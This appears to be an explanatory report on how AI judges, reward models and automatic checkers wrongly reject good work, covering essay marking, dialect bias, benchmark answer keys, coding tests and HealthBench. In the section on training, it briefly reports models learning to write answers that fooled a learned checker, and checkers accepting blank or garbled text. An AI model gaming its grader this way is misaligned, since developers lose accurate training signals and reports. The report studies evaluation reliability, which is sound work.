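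The models' essay result looks very poor, but the human markers did no better. Five people marked every script, and the average rank correlation between pairs of markers was 0.05. If people can't agree on which scripts are best, no grader can agree with them consistently, so the study can't show whether the models are bad at judging physics essays. Yeadon and colleagues recommend checking that human markers agree before asking whether AI can replace them.

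A low average error can also be misleading. Without examples, the average of the five models' marks was 13.4 points away from the human average. When the researchers showed the models five scripts with their human marks, ranging from nearly the worst to nearly the best, the error fell to 3.2 points, less than half the usual gap of 6.8 between two human markers. But the rank correlation was still only 0.03. The models had learned roughly what marks people give, but not which scripts deserved higher ones. A rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that giving every script the same average mark would have produced an error of 2 or 3 points.

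On the school and textbook questions, the models' average mark was off by 8% of the available marks when they had the correct solution and by 13% when they didn't. The human markers were off by about 5%. The solution mainly helped with false acceptances. With it, the number of answers that people had given zero but all five models gave full marks fell from 13 to 2. The number that people had given full marks but all five models gave zero rose from 9 to 12.

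One such question was how much longer a 100-metre pitch is than a 100-yard one. The textbook answer was 9.4 yards, and all five models gave zero to the more exact answer of 9.361. A model answer helps a grader catch wrong numbers, but it can also make the grader stricter about right answers in a different form.

The researchers also gave the models deliberately wrong solutions, for instance with the sign reversed or the number ten times too large. The average error rose to 32%. On five questions worth several marks, every model gave zero to an answer that people had given full marks. A single mistake in an answer key could therefore lead several models to wrongly reject the same answer.

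Disagreement among the models can still help find marking errors on these short questions. The fifth of answers on which they disagreed most accounted for 59% of the total marking error, so a department could have a person check those first. For the essays, the same method did worse than picking scripts at random. The method works where a question has one right answer, because when two models disagree, at least one must be wrong.

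### Judging essays in pairs

The strongest evidence for AI marking comes from No More Marking, a British company that runs writing assessments for schools. Its judges choose the better of two pieces of writing instead of giving marks, and a statistical model turns thousands of these choices into a scale, much as a reward model learns scores from preferences. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* explains that people find it easier to compare two things than to place one on a scale. The company now recommends that AI make 90% of the comparisons.

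Christodoulou and Wheadon, who run No More Marking, report in *The black box of AI assessment* that the company's AI judges agree with people on 82–83% of choices about creative writing, while two people agree on about 85%. They have an interest in the result, but they publish figures from large assessments. One covered about 70,000 pieces by pupils aged roughly 11 to 14. Teachers made 133,983 choices and the AI agreed with 83% of them, according to the company's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*.

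No More Marking says it combines all the human and AI choices into one scale, then checks whether the teacher chose the piece with the higher score. It doesn't compare the teacher's choice with a single choice by the AI.

We can compare these figures with the university results by estimating how often two sets of marks would put a random pair of essays in the same order. Guessing would give 50%. If the marks follow a normal distribution, the rank correlations in the first table correspond to about 73% at Cambridge, 67% at Nottingham and 62% at Manchester Metropolitan. The comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to need explaining.

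No More Marking believes AI assesses writing better by comparing pieces than by marking each one separately. When the company first asked AI to mark each piece, the marks had a correlation of only 0.5 with the same pupils' results on another assessment, according to its *Updates from our AI assessment projects*. The company's *Can you find the AI howler?* calls some of the AI's marks "absolutely baffling". Human comparisons usually reach a correlation of 0.7 or more, and AI comparisons later did about as well. However, the models may have improved between the two trials, so the change of method may not explain the whole gain.

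*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods more directly, using legal work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 tasks at three intended levels of quality, and practising lawyers judged them both in pairs and with a detailed rubric. The order from the pairs had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, and the order from the rubric only 0.15. AI judges showed the same pattern. The difference was smaller for individual judgements and grew much larger when many were combined. Lawyers chose the answer intended to be better in 67% of pairs, while rubric scores put it ahead 54% of the time.

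AI judges don't always grade better by comparing answers than by scoring each one separately. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, cites work on US exams in which an AI judge that compared answers using the rubric did only as well as one that scored each answer against the rubric.

The kind of writing also affects agreement between AI and teachers, which fell to 77% when No More Marking used the same method for history essays. Those essays test knowledge of the subject as well as writing, and university essays depend even more on knowledge and argument. It is also easier to agree on which of two pieces is better when the writers differ widely in ability. The pupils in the large assessment came from three school years, while university students are a more selected group.

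Paired comparison probably explains some of the gap, and differences in the writing and the writers probably explain some of the rest. Researchers could find out how much paired comparison explains by having the same models judge the psychology essays in pairs and having academics judge a sample of those pairs.

In the assessment of 70,000 pieces, teachers only 324 times preferred a piece that scored more than 80 points below the other, a gap of about two standard deviations on the company's scale. Christodoulou and Wheadon say most big disagreements happen because people press the wrong button or are misled by bad handwriting. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could ‘revolutionise’ assessment* reports that in the first trial, teachers who reviewed some of their own choices accepted that the AI was probably right.

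This is good evidence that AI judges rarely make absurd choices about children's writing. But the test favours the AI because it compares one quick human choice, which is more likely to be a mistake, with a score built from many comparisons. Christodoulou and Wheadon also concede that AI still struggles with responses unlike those in its training data. An original and excellent essay could be such a response.

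Comparison doesn't completely remove the bunching of marks either. In an assessment of seven- and eight-year-olds, almost half the schools chose AI judges. Both groups of schools averaged 493, but the standard deviation of scores was 39 with AI judges and 46 without. The company doesn't know why, and the pupils in the two groups may have differed.

When AI makes 90% of the comparisons, two people still judge each piece, and AI judges compare it about eighteen times. If both people prefer an unusual piece and the AI judges don't, its score will mostly reflect the AI's judgments. The company gives schools a list of disagreements ranked by size, so a teacher who reads it could notice the piece.

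## Reward models that score dialect and human writing

Like No More Marking's scale, a reward model is built from choices between pairs of texts. But No More Marking only has to place pieces that its judges have compared, while a reward model also has to score texts that nobody has compared, including some unlike anything in its training. Researchers have tested how reward models handle African American English by giving them the same content in two dialects. Others have asked AI judges to choose between human-written and machine-written descriptions of the same thing.

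### From choices to scores

The predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference between the scores that the reward model gives them:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that A wins is 1 / (1 + 0.449), or about 69%. Training then changes the model to make the rater's choice more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice, which is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B. A less probable choice also moves the scores more, so choosing B would move them about twice as much as choosing A.

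The formula uses only differences, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing.

Training corrects the model only on the kinds of text in the pairs. If almost none of the answers are in a certain dialect, training does little to correct the model when it misjudges that dialect. The model may also learn a misleading pattern. For example, if unusual spellings appear mainly in careless answers that raters rejected, the model may lower the score for any unusual spelling, including those of a dialect.

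A standard reward model outputs a single number whether or not it was trained on similar text, so the user gets no warning when a score is unreliable. The Texas engine, by contrast, sends essays with many unfamiliar words to a person. A 3-point gap between two reward model scores means a predicted 95% probability that the higher-scored response is preferred, even if both scores are little better than guesses.

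An ordinary accuracy test can easily miss the problem too. Suppose 1% of the test pairs are in dialect, and the model picks the better answer in 68% of those and 88% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 87.8%, compared with 88% if it did equally well on dialect.

### The same answers in two dialects

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on RewardBench, a public collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They removed the items containing computer code, leaving 1,843. They then used software to rewrite each prompt and both answers in African American English. Ten grammar rules made changes such as dropping "is", and ten sound rules changed spellings to match pronunciation. "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

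The rules are meant to change a text's form but not its content, so the better answer should still be better. Three speakers of the dialect had checked the grammar rules and found each at least 91% accurate. Linguistics students who speak it had rated texts rewritten with the pronunciation rules at 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but 3.01 for sounding natural.

Pairing the texts compares each answer with a version of itself in another dialect. This avoids a weakness in the studies of e-rater and African American candidates, where the groups' essays may have differed in quality.

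All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often in African American English than in standard English, where their accuracy ranged from 70% to 89%. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 percentage points and averaged 4, which is about 74 more wrong choices in 1,843 pairs. It was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

Some of these errors are false rejections of correct answers. When scoring answers to 45 divided by 9, one model scored 5 above 22.5 in standard English, but 22.5 above 5 in the rewritten version. Another model scored a correct definition of identity theft below a refusal to answer.

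The division example also shows a weakness of the method. The rewritten answer was "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", which hardly anybody would write. Other answers contain spellings such as "infermation" and "divusity". A reward model could score these lower because they look garbled, even if it had no particular bias against the dialect. Ruling this out would have required a third version with equally odd spellings unrelated to African American English.

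Mire and colleagues also compared the scores that the same text received in each dialect. On the RewardBench answers, all 17 models gave the standard version a higher score on average. Effect sizes ranged from 0.44 to 1.03; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

The result was different for 2,365 texts, mostly tweets, that people had written or spoken in African American English. Each was paired with a human translation into standard English. Six models scored the standard versions higher, nine scored the African American English versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. Mire and colleagues point out that tweets are unlike the text that reward models normally score, and that they had to submit the tweets without a prompt. The models may also react worse to dialect produced by rules than to dialect that people actually write or speak. The study can't separate these explanations.

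Even when the prompt was in African American English, all 17 models gave higher scores to answers in standard English than to the same answers in the dialect. Training a chatbot on these scores would steer it towards standard English. That is not obviously an error, as scoring a wrong answer above a right one would be, because users may want answers in standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

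Mire and colleagues then looked for African American English in the training data. They found public training pairs for 13 of the models, sampled up to 30,000 examples from each collection, and used a classifier to estimate how closely the text resembled the dialect. The collections averaged between 5% and 8%. RewardBench's original answers, which are in standard English, scored 6%, and the human-written dialect texts scored 39%. The researchers call the dialect's rarity in the training pairs a plausible partial explanation for the lower accuracy. But the pairs for all 13 models had similarly little of it, so comparing the models can't show whether more would have helped. Testing that would require retraining a reward model with more dialect in the pairs.

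### Changing only the dialect of the question

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested ten other reward models and found a less consistent pattern. It used 1,200 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning, each written in both standard and African American English. Each model scored the same correct answer to both versions of a problem, and Yang subtracted one score from the other. If only content affected the scores, the average difference would be zero.

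For eight of the ten models it was not. Five of the eight gave the answer a higher score when the question was in standard English, and three when it was in African American English. The direction also depended on the task:

| Task | Average score with the standard English question, minus the average with the African American English one |
|---|---|
| Programming | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
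| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

These effects were all small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Their direction also differed between two reward models that the research institute Ai2 built from versions of the same language model. The one built from the raw version favoured standard English by 0.41, while the one built from the version trained to follow instructions favoured African American English by 0.19.

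Yang also had the models score single words and word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Each word or fragment, such as "wanna" or "regardless", appeared in only one of the dialects. The dialect words got higher scores on average. Yang concludes that reward models do not simply penalise dialect vocabulary and that context matters. That may be right, but the words also differ in meaning, so this test is weaker evidence than a comparison of matched texts.

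Yang's small and changeable effects are compatible with the larger ones in *Rejected Dialects* because the two studies changed different things. Yang rewrote only the question, so the result shows how the models react to the asker's dialect. Mire and colleagues also rewrote the answers, so their test is closer to the situation of someone whose work is being graded.

A shift caused by the question may not matter much, because a reward model usually ranks answers to the same question. Suppose a question in dialect lowers the right answer's score from 2.0 to 1.6 and the wrong answer's from 1.0 to 0.6. The gap is still 1, so the right answer still ranks higher with a probability of 73%. Yang scored only correct answers, so we don't know whether wrong answers shifted by the same amount or whether the models made more mistakes.

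*Rejected Dialects* did count mistakes, but it used dialect generated by rules. It also rewrote the question and the answers together when it measured accuracy, so either could have caused the drop. The material differs too, since RewardBench includes everyday requests and safety tests, while Yang used reasoning problems. To find out how often reward models would reject good work by speakers of African American English, researchers would need pairs of answers that speakers wrote themselves, with one answer in each pair known to be better.

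### Human-written and machine-written descriptions

Human writing can be at a disadvantage even when it is in a standard dialect. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to choose between two products, two research papers or two films. Both options were the same item, described once by a person and once by a language model.

The researchers tried to keep the content equal, with varying success. For 109 products, GPT-4 turned the human advertisement into a list of facts, and each of the five models wrote a new advertisement from the list. For 100 research papers, the models read the full text and wrote an abstract of about the same length as the original. For 250 films, the models got only the title and year and had to write the plot summary from memory. The judges saw every pair in both orders.

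Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of text, made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the machine-written description.

| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: AI judges | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
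| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Nobody independently established that the human texts were as good as the machine-written ones. The only check was the human assistants' choices, which Laurito and colleagues treat as a plausible upper limit on any real advantage in quality. By that standard, the products give the clearest evidence of bias, since people usually preferred the human advertisement and the AI judges usually preferred the machine-written one. People also leaned towards GPT-4's text for papers (61%, against 78% for the AI judges) and films (58%, against 70%), so at most the difference between those rates is bias. There was no such difference for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

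The human figures may also be slightly too low. In *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), a first version of the study, people chose GPT-3.5's advertisements 94 times and human ones 185 times, and had no preference 42 times. The 29% in the table matches GPT-3.5's share of all these responses. Without the undecided ones, its share would be 34%, still far below the AI judges' 66%.

The AI judges' figures may be too low as well, because some models often picked whichever description came first (or second). Showing each pair in both orders keeps this bias from helping either author, but it pulls the result towards 50%. A judge that always picked the first description would score exactly 50%, even if it would otherwise strongly favour one author.

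### A shared taste or favouritism

A natural explanation is that each model favours its own writing. If so, using a judge from a different developer could protect human writers. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this explanation with data from Laurito and colleagues, in which the same five models were both writers and judges. Żatuchin could therefore check whether a judge chose its own text more often than expected, given how often all the judges chose that text and how often that judge chose machine-written text in general.

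Across 21,828 valid choices, the extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a preference of 5 points, so a large preference is unlikely, but the test could easily have missed one of 2 or 3 points. By contrast, each of the five judges chose GPT-4's advertisements 77% to 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest, but the data are public.

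The result fits the agreement among models on the psychology essays. If the judges have the same preference, adding a judge from another company will not remove it.

A shared taste may come from familiarity. Żatuchin cites research in which AI judges gave higher scores to text they could easily predict, whoever had written it. Language models tend to produce predictable text, so such a judge would favour other models' writing as well as its own.

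Żatuchin's result should not be applied to every judge and every kind of text, because the five models date from 2024 or earlier and a study of CVs found that models favour their own writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang tested models that screen job applicants. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), the models preferred CVs they had generated to those written by people or by other models, even when the researchers controlled for content quality. The abstract puts the bias against human-written CVs at 68% to 88% across major models.

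### Stories that people rated about equal

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) comes closer to showing that the human writing was as good. It uses 100 stories by people from a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human raters and an AI judge scored the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without being told who or what wrote them.

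The human raters gave the machine-written stories significantly higher marks only for authenticity and elaboration. The AI judge gave them significantly higher marks on all eleven qualities. For novelty, the AI judge's averages were 4.90 for the machine-written stories and 4.20 for the human-written ones, while the human raters' averages were 3.18 and 3.03.

Statistical significance exaggerates the contrast between the judge and the human raters in some places. For overall creativity, the judge gave 5.00 to the models and 4.90 to the people, a gap of 0.10. The human raters' gap was 0.11, but it was not significant because their marks varied more. The judge also gave every machine-written story a 5 for creativity, the top of its scale, so its scores could not have shown a larger preference.

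The judge was not much better at ranking the human stories against each other. Its marks had a rank correlation with the human raters' marks of only 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Tutone and colleagues used a single open-weight judge, and the people and the models wrote from different prompts. The study is still better evidence of a false rejection than the film summaries, because human raters thought the two groups of stories were about equally good.

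### Which readers set the standard

People often like machine-edited text too. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers chose AI-edited research abstracts 45% of the time, and human-written and fully machine-written ones 27–28% each. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) also tended to prefer scientific texts that a model had improved, especially for clarity and excitement, though they preferred the originals in a substantial share of cases. An AI judge that favours an edited abstract may simply share the preference of many readers.

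Trained and general readers can disagree about whether human or machine-written literary prose is better. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared excerpts by expert writers with machine-written ones, using 28 readers trained in master's programmes in creative writing and 516 general readers with a college education. When the AI worked only from a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, with odds of nearly eight to one on quality, while the general readers favoured the machine-written excerpts.

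The trained readers also agreed with one another much more about quality, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.41, compared with 0.08 among the general readers. Their verdict is therefore the stronger evidence, and by that standard an AI judge with the general readers' taste would reject expert prose that deserved to win.

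## Automatic checkers that reject correct answers

Most questions in mathematics and physics have a right answer that does not depend on taste. They are popular for testing and training AI models because a program can compare a model's answer with a stored correct one, called the key. False rejections are also easier to prove on these questions, since an expert can redo the calculation. Since 2025, several teams have re-marked rejected answers and found that a large share were correct.

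### How a checker compares an answer with the key

A rule-based checker finds the model's final answer, which the model usually has to put in a box or another marked place. It converts the answer and the answer key to a standard form, applies hand-written rules to decide whether they are equal, and gives a 1 if they are and a 0 if not. An AI judge instead reads the question, the key and the answer, and decides whether the answer and the key mean the same thing. Some developers use both, and show the AI judge only the answers that the rules reject. Coding benchmarks usually have tests instead of a key, which run the model's code and check that it behaves as expected.

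Automatic checkers most often reject a correct answer because its form differs from the key's. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of 0.5π for an angle of 90° and "180 minutes" for "3 hours". PHYBench, a physics benchmark, scores a formula by how closely its structure matches the key. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P. The key was √6P/18. A model answered P/(3√6) and got no points, although multiplying the top and bottom by √6 gives the key.

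A valid but unusual method can lose marks when the grader also marks the working. Mark schemes at the International Physics Olympiad split each solution into many small steps that earn points separately. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports that an AI system solved some parts very differently from the official solution, and that essentially correct solutions sometimes skip a minor step. The researchers marked by hand and did not penalise gaps that an expert could easily fill. A program that applied the scheme literally would have taken points off.

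Sometimes the answer key is wrong. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that software can also change the expression in a correct key when reading it into a checker. Or the question may omit something the answer depends on. One question in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, asked for the energy of a magnetic system without saying which of two common conventions to use. The two give energies that differ by a factor of four, so a model could follow a standard convention and still be marked wrong.

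### Two error rates for mathematics checkers

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics collections used to train AI models. They had models of different strengths answer them, and GPT-4o labelled 8,000 answers as right or wrong. When people labelled 1,000 of the same answers, they agreed with GPT-4o almost completely. Popular rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and 22% in the most difficult collection. One of the checkers rejected 53% of correct answers to general science questions.

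The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues explain that only the stronger models could solve the questions with complicated answers, which are the hardest for rules to compare.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 38.5%, but this is the share of rejected answers that two language models judged correct. The researchers had a small model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems, and kept the 226,000 answers that were in the required format but that a rule-based checker had marked wrong. The two language models agreed that 87,000 of these were correct. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 themselves and found only one mistake.

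The 38.5% figure is the share of rejected answers that were correct, but the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all answers, which makes the checker look much worse than it was. If the checker accepted all the other answers, it rejected only about 10% of the correct ones. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because some of the other answers must have lacked the required format. The 38.5% and 10% figures differ for the same reason as in the earlier example, where a test failed 2% of competent candidates but 30% of the people who failed were competent.

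### Physics answers re-marked by experts

In the study by Ansari and colleagues, physicists reviewed questions from six benchmarks in their own fields. For four of the benchmarks, they reviewed only questions on which all of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts had been marked wrong, and decided what had caused each failure.

| Benchmark | Original marking | Cases | Flawed question or key | Grader's error | Model's error |
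|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | Rules | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | Rules | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | Rules and AI judge | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | AI judge | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

The model was at fault in only 12 of these 250 cases. The grader was at fault in 88 of 130 cases on the two benchmarks that used only rules, but in 7 of 120 on the two that used an AI judge. This suggests that AI judges are much better at recognising a correct answer written in a different form, although the benchmarks also had different questions. AI judges do little to prevent mistakes caused by a wrong answer key, because they compare each answer with the key.

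The study's corrected scores call for more caution. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics, the physics part of a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the researchers removed 86 flawed questions, leaving 116 of the original 202. They had found the flawed questions by looking where the model was marked wrong, and removing such questions raises the score whether or not the model had solved them. The scores correspond to about 96 correct answers before the removal and about 91 after, so the rise came from the shorter list. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had often solved the removed questions and only the answer key was wrong.

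CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and other condensed matter, gives a fairer comparison. Experts reviewed every question, repaired 29 and removed only one. With the same AI judge, the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after these changes. Some repairs added a missing assumption, which may have made a question easier, but most of the rise must come from better answer keys and clearer questions.

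### Tests that refuse working code

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model gets a description of a problem, often a bug, and changes the code to fix it. The benchmark checks the fix by running hidden tests. These tests come from the original programmer's fix, so they may require details that aren't in the description.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review by engineers of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description left out. For example, the tests for one task load a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a programmer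 who solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests start.

OpenAI reviewed only 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and chose ones that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. The company withdrew its recommendation. Some of the broken tasks don't cause false rejections, because their tests are so weak that incomplete fixes pass.

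In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (November 2026), Aggarwal and Hu estimated how many tasks have tests that are too strict. Two AI judges read each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both thought the tests would reject some reasonable correct fix. Among tasks whose status was already known, the judges flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the good ones. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro. In one flagged task, a date-entry form crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The description only requires a fix for the crash, but the test also requires the form to return the exact text "0-0-0".

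Aggarwal and Hu then had an AI model loosen the strict tests and ran them on 2,186 failed fixes by 30 leading coding systems, and 61% passed. Some of these fixes may still be wrong, because loosening any test lets more code through. For comparison, they also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of 417 failed fixes passed. The difference is good evidence that the flagged tests had rejected working code, but 61% is an upper limit on how often they did.

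Hidden tests also accept incorrect fixes. *SWE-ABS* (2026) ran stricter tests on 11,041 fixes that had passed the originals, also from 30 leading systems, and rejected 2,184 of them, an average of about 73 tasks per system. If every fix that passed the loosened tests counted as correct, each system would gain 33 to 60 tasks, with a median of 45. On these figures, the original tests wrongly accept more fixes than they wrongly reject. The comparison is rough, because the 30 systems may not be the same and the stricter tests may reject some correct fixes.

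### What a false rejection does in training

Developers also use checkers to train models by reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a question, and the checker's 1 or 0 for each attempt replaces a reward model's score. In Xu and colleagues' method, the training program subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

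Suppose a model makes eight attempts, four of them correct, and the checker rejects one of the correct ones. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.48.

| Attempts | Reward | Reward minus average | After dividing | With a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct, accepted | 1 | +0.625 | +1.29 | +1 |
| 1 correct, rejected | 0 | −0.375 | −0.77 | +1 |
| 4 wrong | 0 | −0.375 | −0.77 | −1 |

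The rejected answer is 0.375 below the average, or −0.77 after dividing by the standard deviation, so training pushes it down as much as the wrong answers. Training also pushes the three accepted answers up more than it should, so the model may learn to prefer their format. That is harmless if the only difference is where a bracket goes, but not if the checker only recognises answers reached in a particular way.

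If only one of the eight attempts is correct and the checker rejects it, every reward is 0. No attempt scores above or below the average, so the model learns nothing from the question. With a perfect checker, the correct attempt would have got +0.875, or +2.65 after dividing by the standard deviation, a much stronger push than any in the table. False rejections therefore do the most damage on questions that the model can only just solve.

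Checkers' errors are not random. A wrong or oddly written answer key can make a checker reject every correct attempt at a question, and then the model learns nothing from that question, however good the model becomes. If a checker instead rejected 14% of correct answers at random, it would reject four correct attempts at the same question only about once in 2,600 times.

Xu and colleagues measured how often this happened. Early in training, the checker rejected every attempt at 50% of the questions, but the language models that re-marked the answers rejected every attempt at only 35%. So about three in ten of the questions that seemed too hard had at least one correct attempt. The gap narrowed later in training, as the model solved more of the questions.

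### Training with fewer false rejections

To reduce the errors, Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck answers that the rules had rejected. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice on 5,000 questions prone to false rejections, once with the rules alone and once with TinyV added. Adding TinyV raised the trained model's score from 58.6% to 68.7% on 250 questions whose answers are hard to check. Scores on three ordinary mathematics benchmarks changed little (+1.0, +0.8 and −1.2 points). The rule-based checker graded these benchmarks, so it may have rejected some correct answers that the model trained with TinyV had learned to write in other forms.

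When Huang and colleagues also let a small language model review the answers that the rules rejected, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3 points, from 55.0% to 57.3%. The gain was 3.6 points when they trained on general science questions, where the rules missed over half of the correct answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) similarly found that a strong AI checker matters most when answers are hard to compare.

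A more accurate checker does not always give better training. Huang and colleagues trained a language model to check answers, and it judged labelled answers more accurately than the untrained version. But when it was used to train another model, that model learned to write answers that fooled it, and the final gain was only 0.6 points. In separate tests, checkers that write out their reasoning sometimes accepted blank characters or garbled text as correct. Checkers that give only a verdict were much harder to fool.

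There is reason to tolerate some false rejections when a checker is used to train a model. A false rejection usually wastes one attempt, but if the model can repeat a wrong answer that the checker accepts, it earns full reward every time, and training makes that error increasingly common. Rules that reject 14% of correct answers but accept almost no wrong ones may therefore be safer than a checker that makes fewer errors overall.

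### When the answer is better than the key

Experts sometimes make mistakes when they write the answer keys for difficult benchmarks. These mistakes matter little while models are weak. Suppose 5 keys in a set of 100 are wrong, and a model solves 60 of the questions, including 3 of those 5. The checker marks 43 answers wrong, and only 3 of them (7%) are correct. A stronger model that solves 98 questions, including all 5 with wrong keys, has 7 answers marked wrong, of which 5 (71%) are correct. A perfect model would score 95%, lower than the 100% for a model that repeated the experts' five mistakes and got everything else right.

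Automatic checking rejected correct answers in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a set of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers avoided an AI judge because it might make errors when comparing formulas. Instead, they gave a value for each quantity and asked for a number that would be hard to guess.

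The researchers first thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several problems wrong. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The experts corrected these errors, and Astra's answers to those problems all turned out to be right. Its final score was 49 out of 50. The problem it missed asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it either.

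The corrections are convincing because the experts had the most reason to defend their own solutions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also gave the right number on 46 of the 49 problems that Astra solved. Two models are unlikely to reach the same long decimal by chance, so this agreement is stronger evidence than agreement on an essay mark, though both could have used the same mistaken formula from a published paper. Having the expert redo the calculation before seeing the model's answer would be a stronger check.

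Chandra and colleagues noticed the errors because a strong model disagreed with the key. Checking such disagreements is an efficient way to find bad keys, but it misses cases where the model and the expert made the same mistake. It also tends to raise scores, much as appeals do in Texas, where a rescore can never lower a mark. A fair audit would also recheck a random sample of the answers that matched the key.

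When a model and an answer key disagree, deciding which is right gets harder as models improve. A weaker AI judge is little help, because it may be unable to follow the solution and will tend to trust the key, as some judges did when Yeadon and colleagues gave them wrong keys. Checks that don't depend on the judge being more capable than the model, such as a formal proof or a numerical solution by another method, provide better evidence.

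### Doctors' answers on HealthBench

Medical advice rarely has a single right answer that a program can check. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, instead uses a separate list of criteria for each of its 5,000 health conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 doctors from 60 countries wrote the lists, which contain 48,562 different criteria. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria an answer meets.

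OpenAI also asked doctors to write answers, and those written without AI help scored lowest, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its models already "outperform experts in writing responses". The low scores could mean that the doctors gave poor advice, that the format didn't suit them, or that the AI judge marked their answers unfairly.

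The format could affect the score. Suppose someone describes crushing chest pain, and the grading list gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 6 for naming warning signs, 5 for explaining possible causes and 4 for saying what to do while waiting. A doctor who writes "Call an ambulance now" gets 10 of the 25 points, while a chatbot that writes four paragraphs can get all 25. The doctor's answer may be just as good for the patient, or better, because it is quicker to read.

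One of OpenAI's results suggests that the doctors knew more than their scores showed. They could improve answers by models from September 2024 by editing them, even though these answers had scored higher than the doctors' own, so they must have had relevant knowledge that they left out when they wrote from scratch. By April 2025, however, the newest models outperformed the doctors without such editing, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

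Lack of time doesn't seem to explain it either. In HealthBench Professional, a harder version that OpenAI released in 2026, doctors had unlimited time and internet access but scored 43.7, compared with 59.0 for OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. This version also penalises very long answers, which should reduce the advantage of listing everything. About a third of its examples came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses, so the choice of questions probably didn't favour AI.

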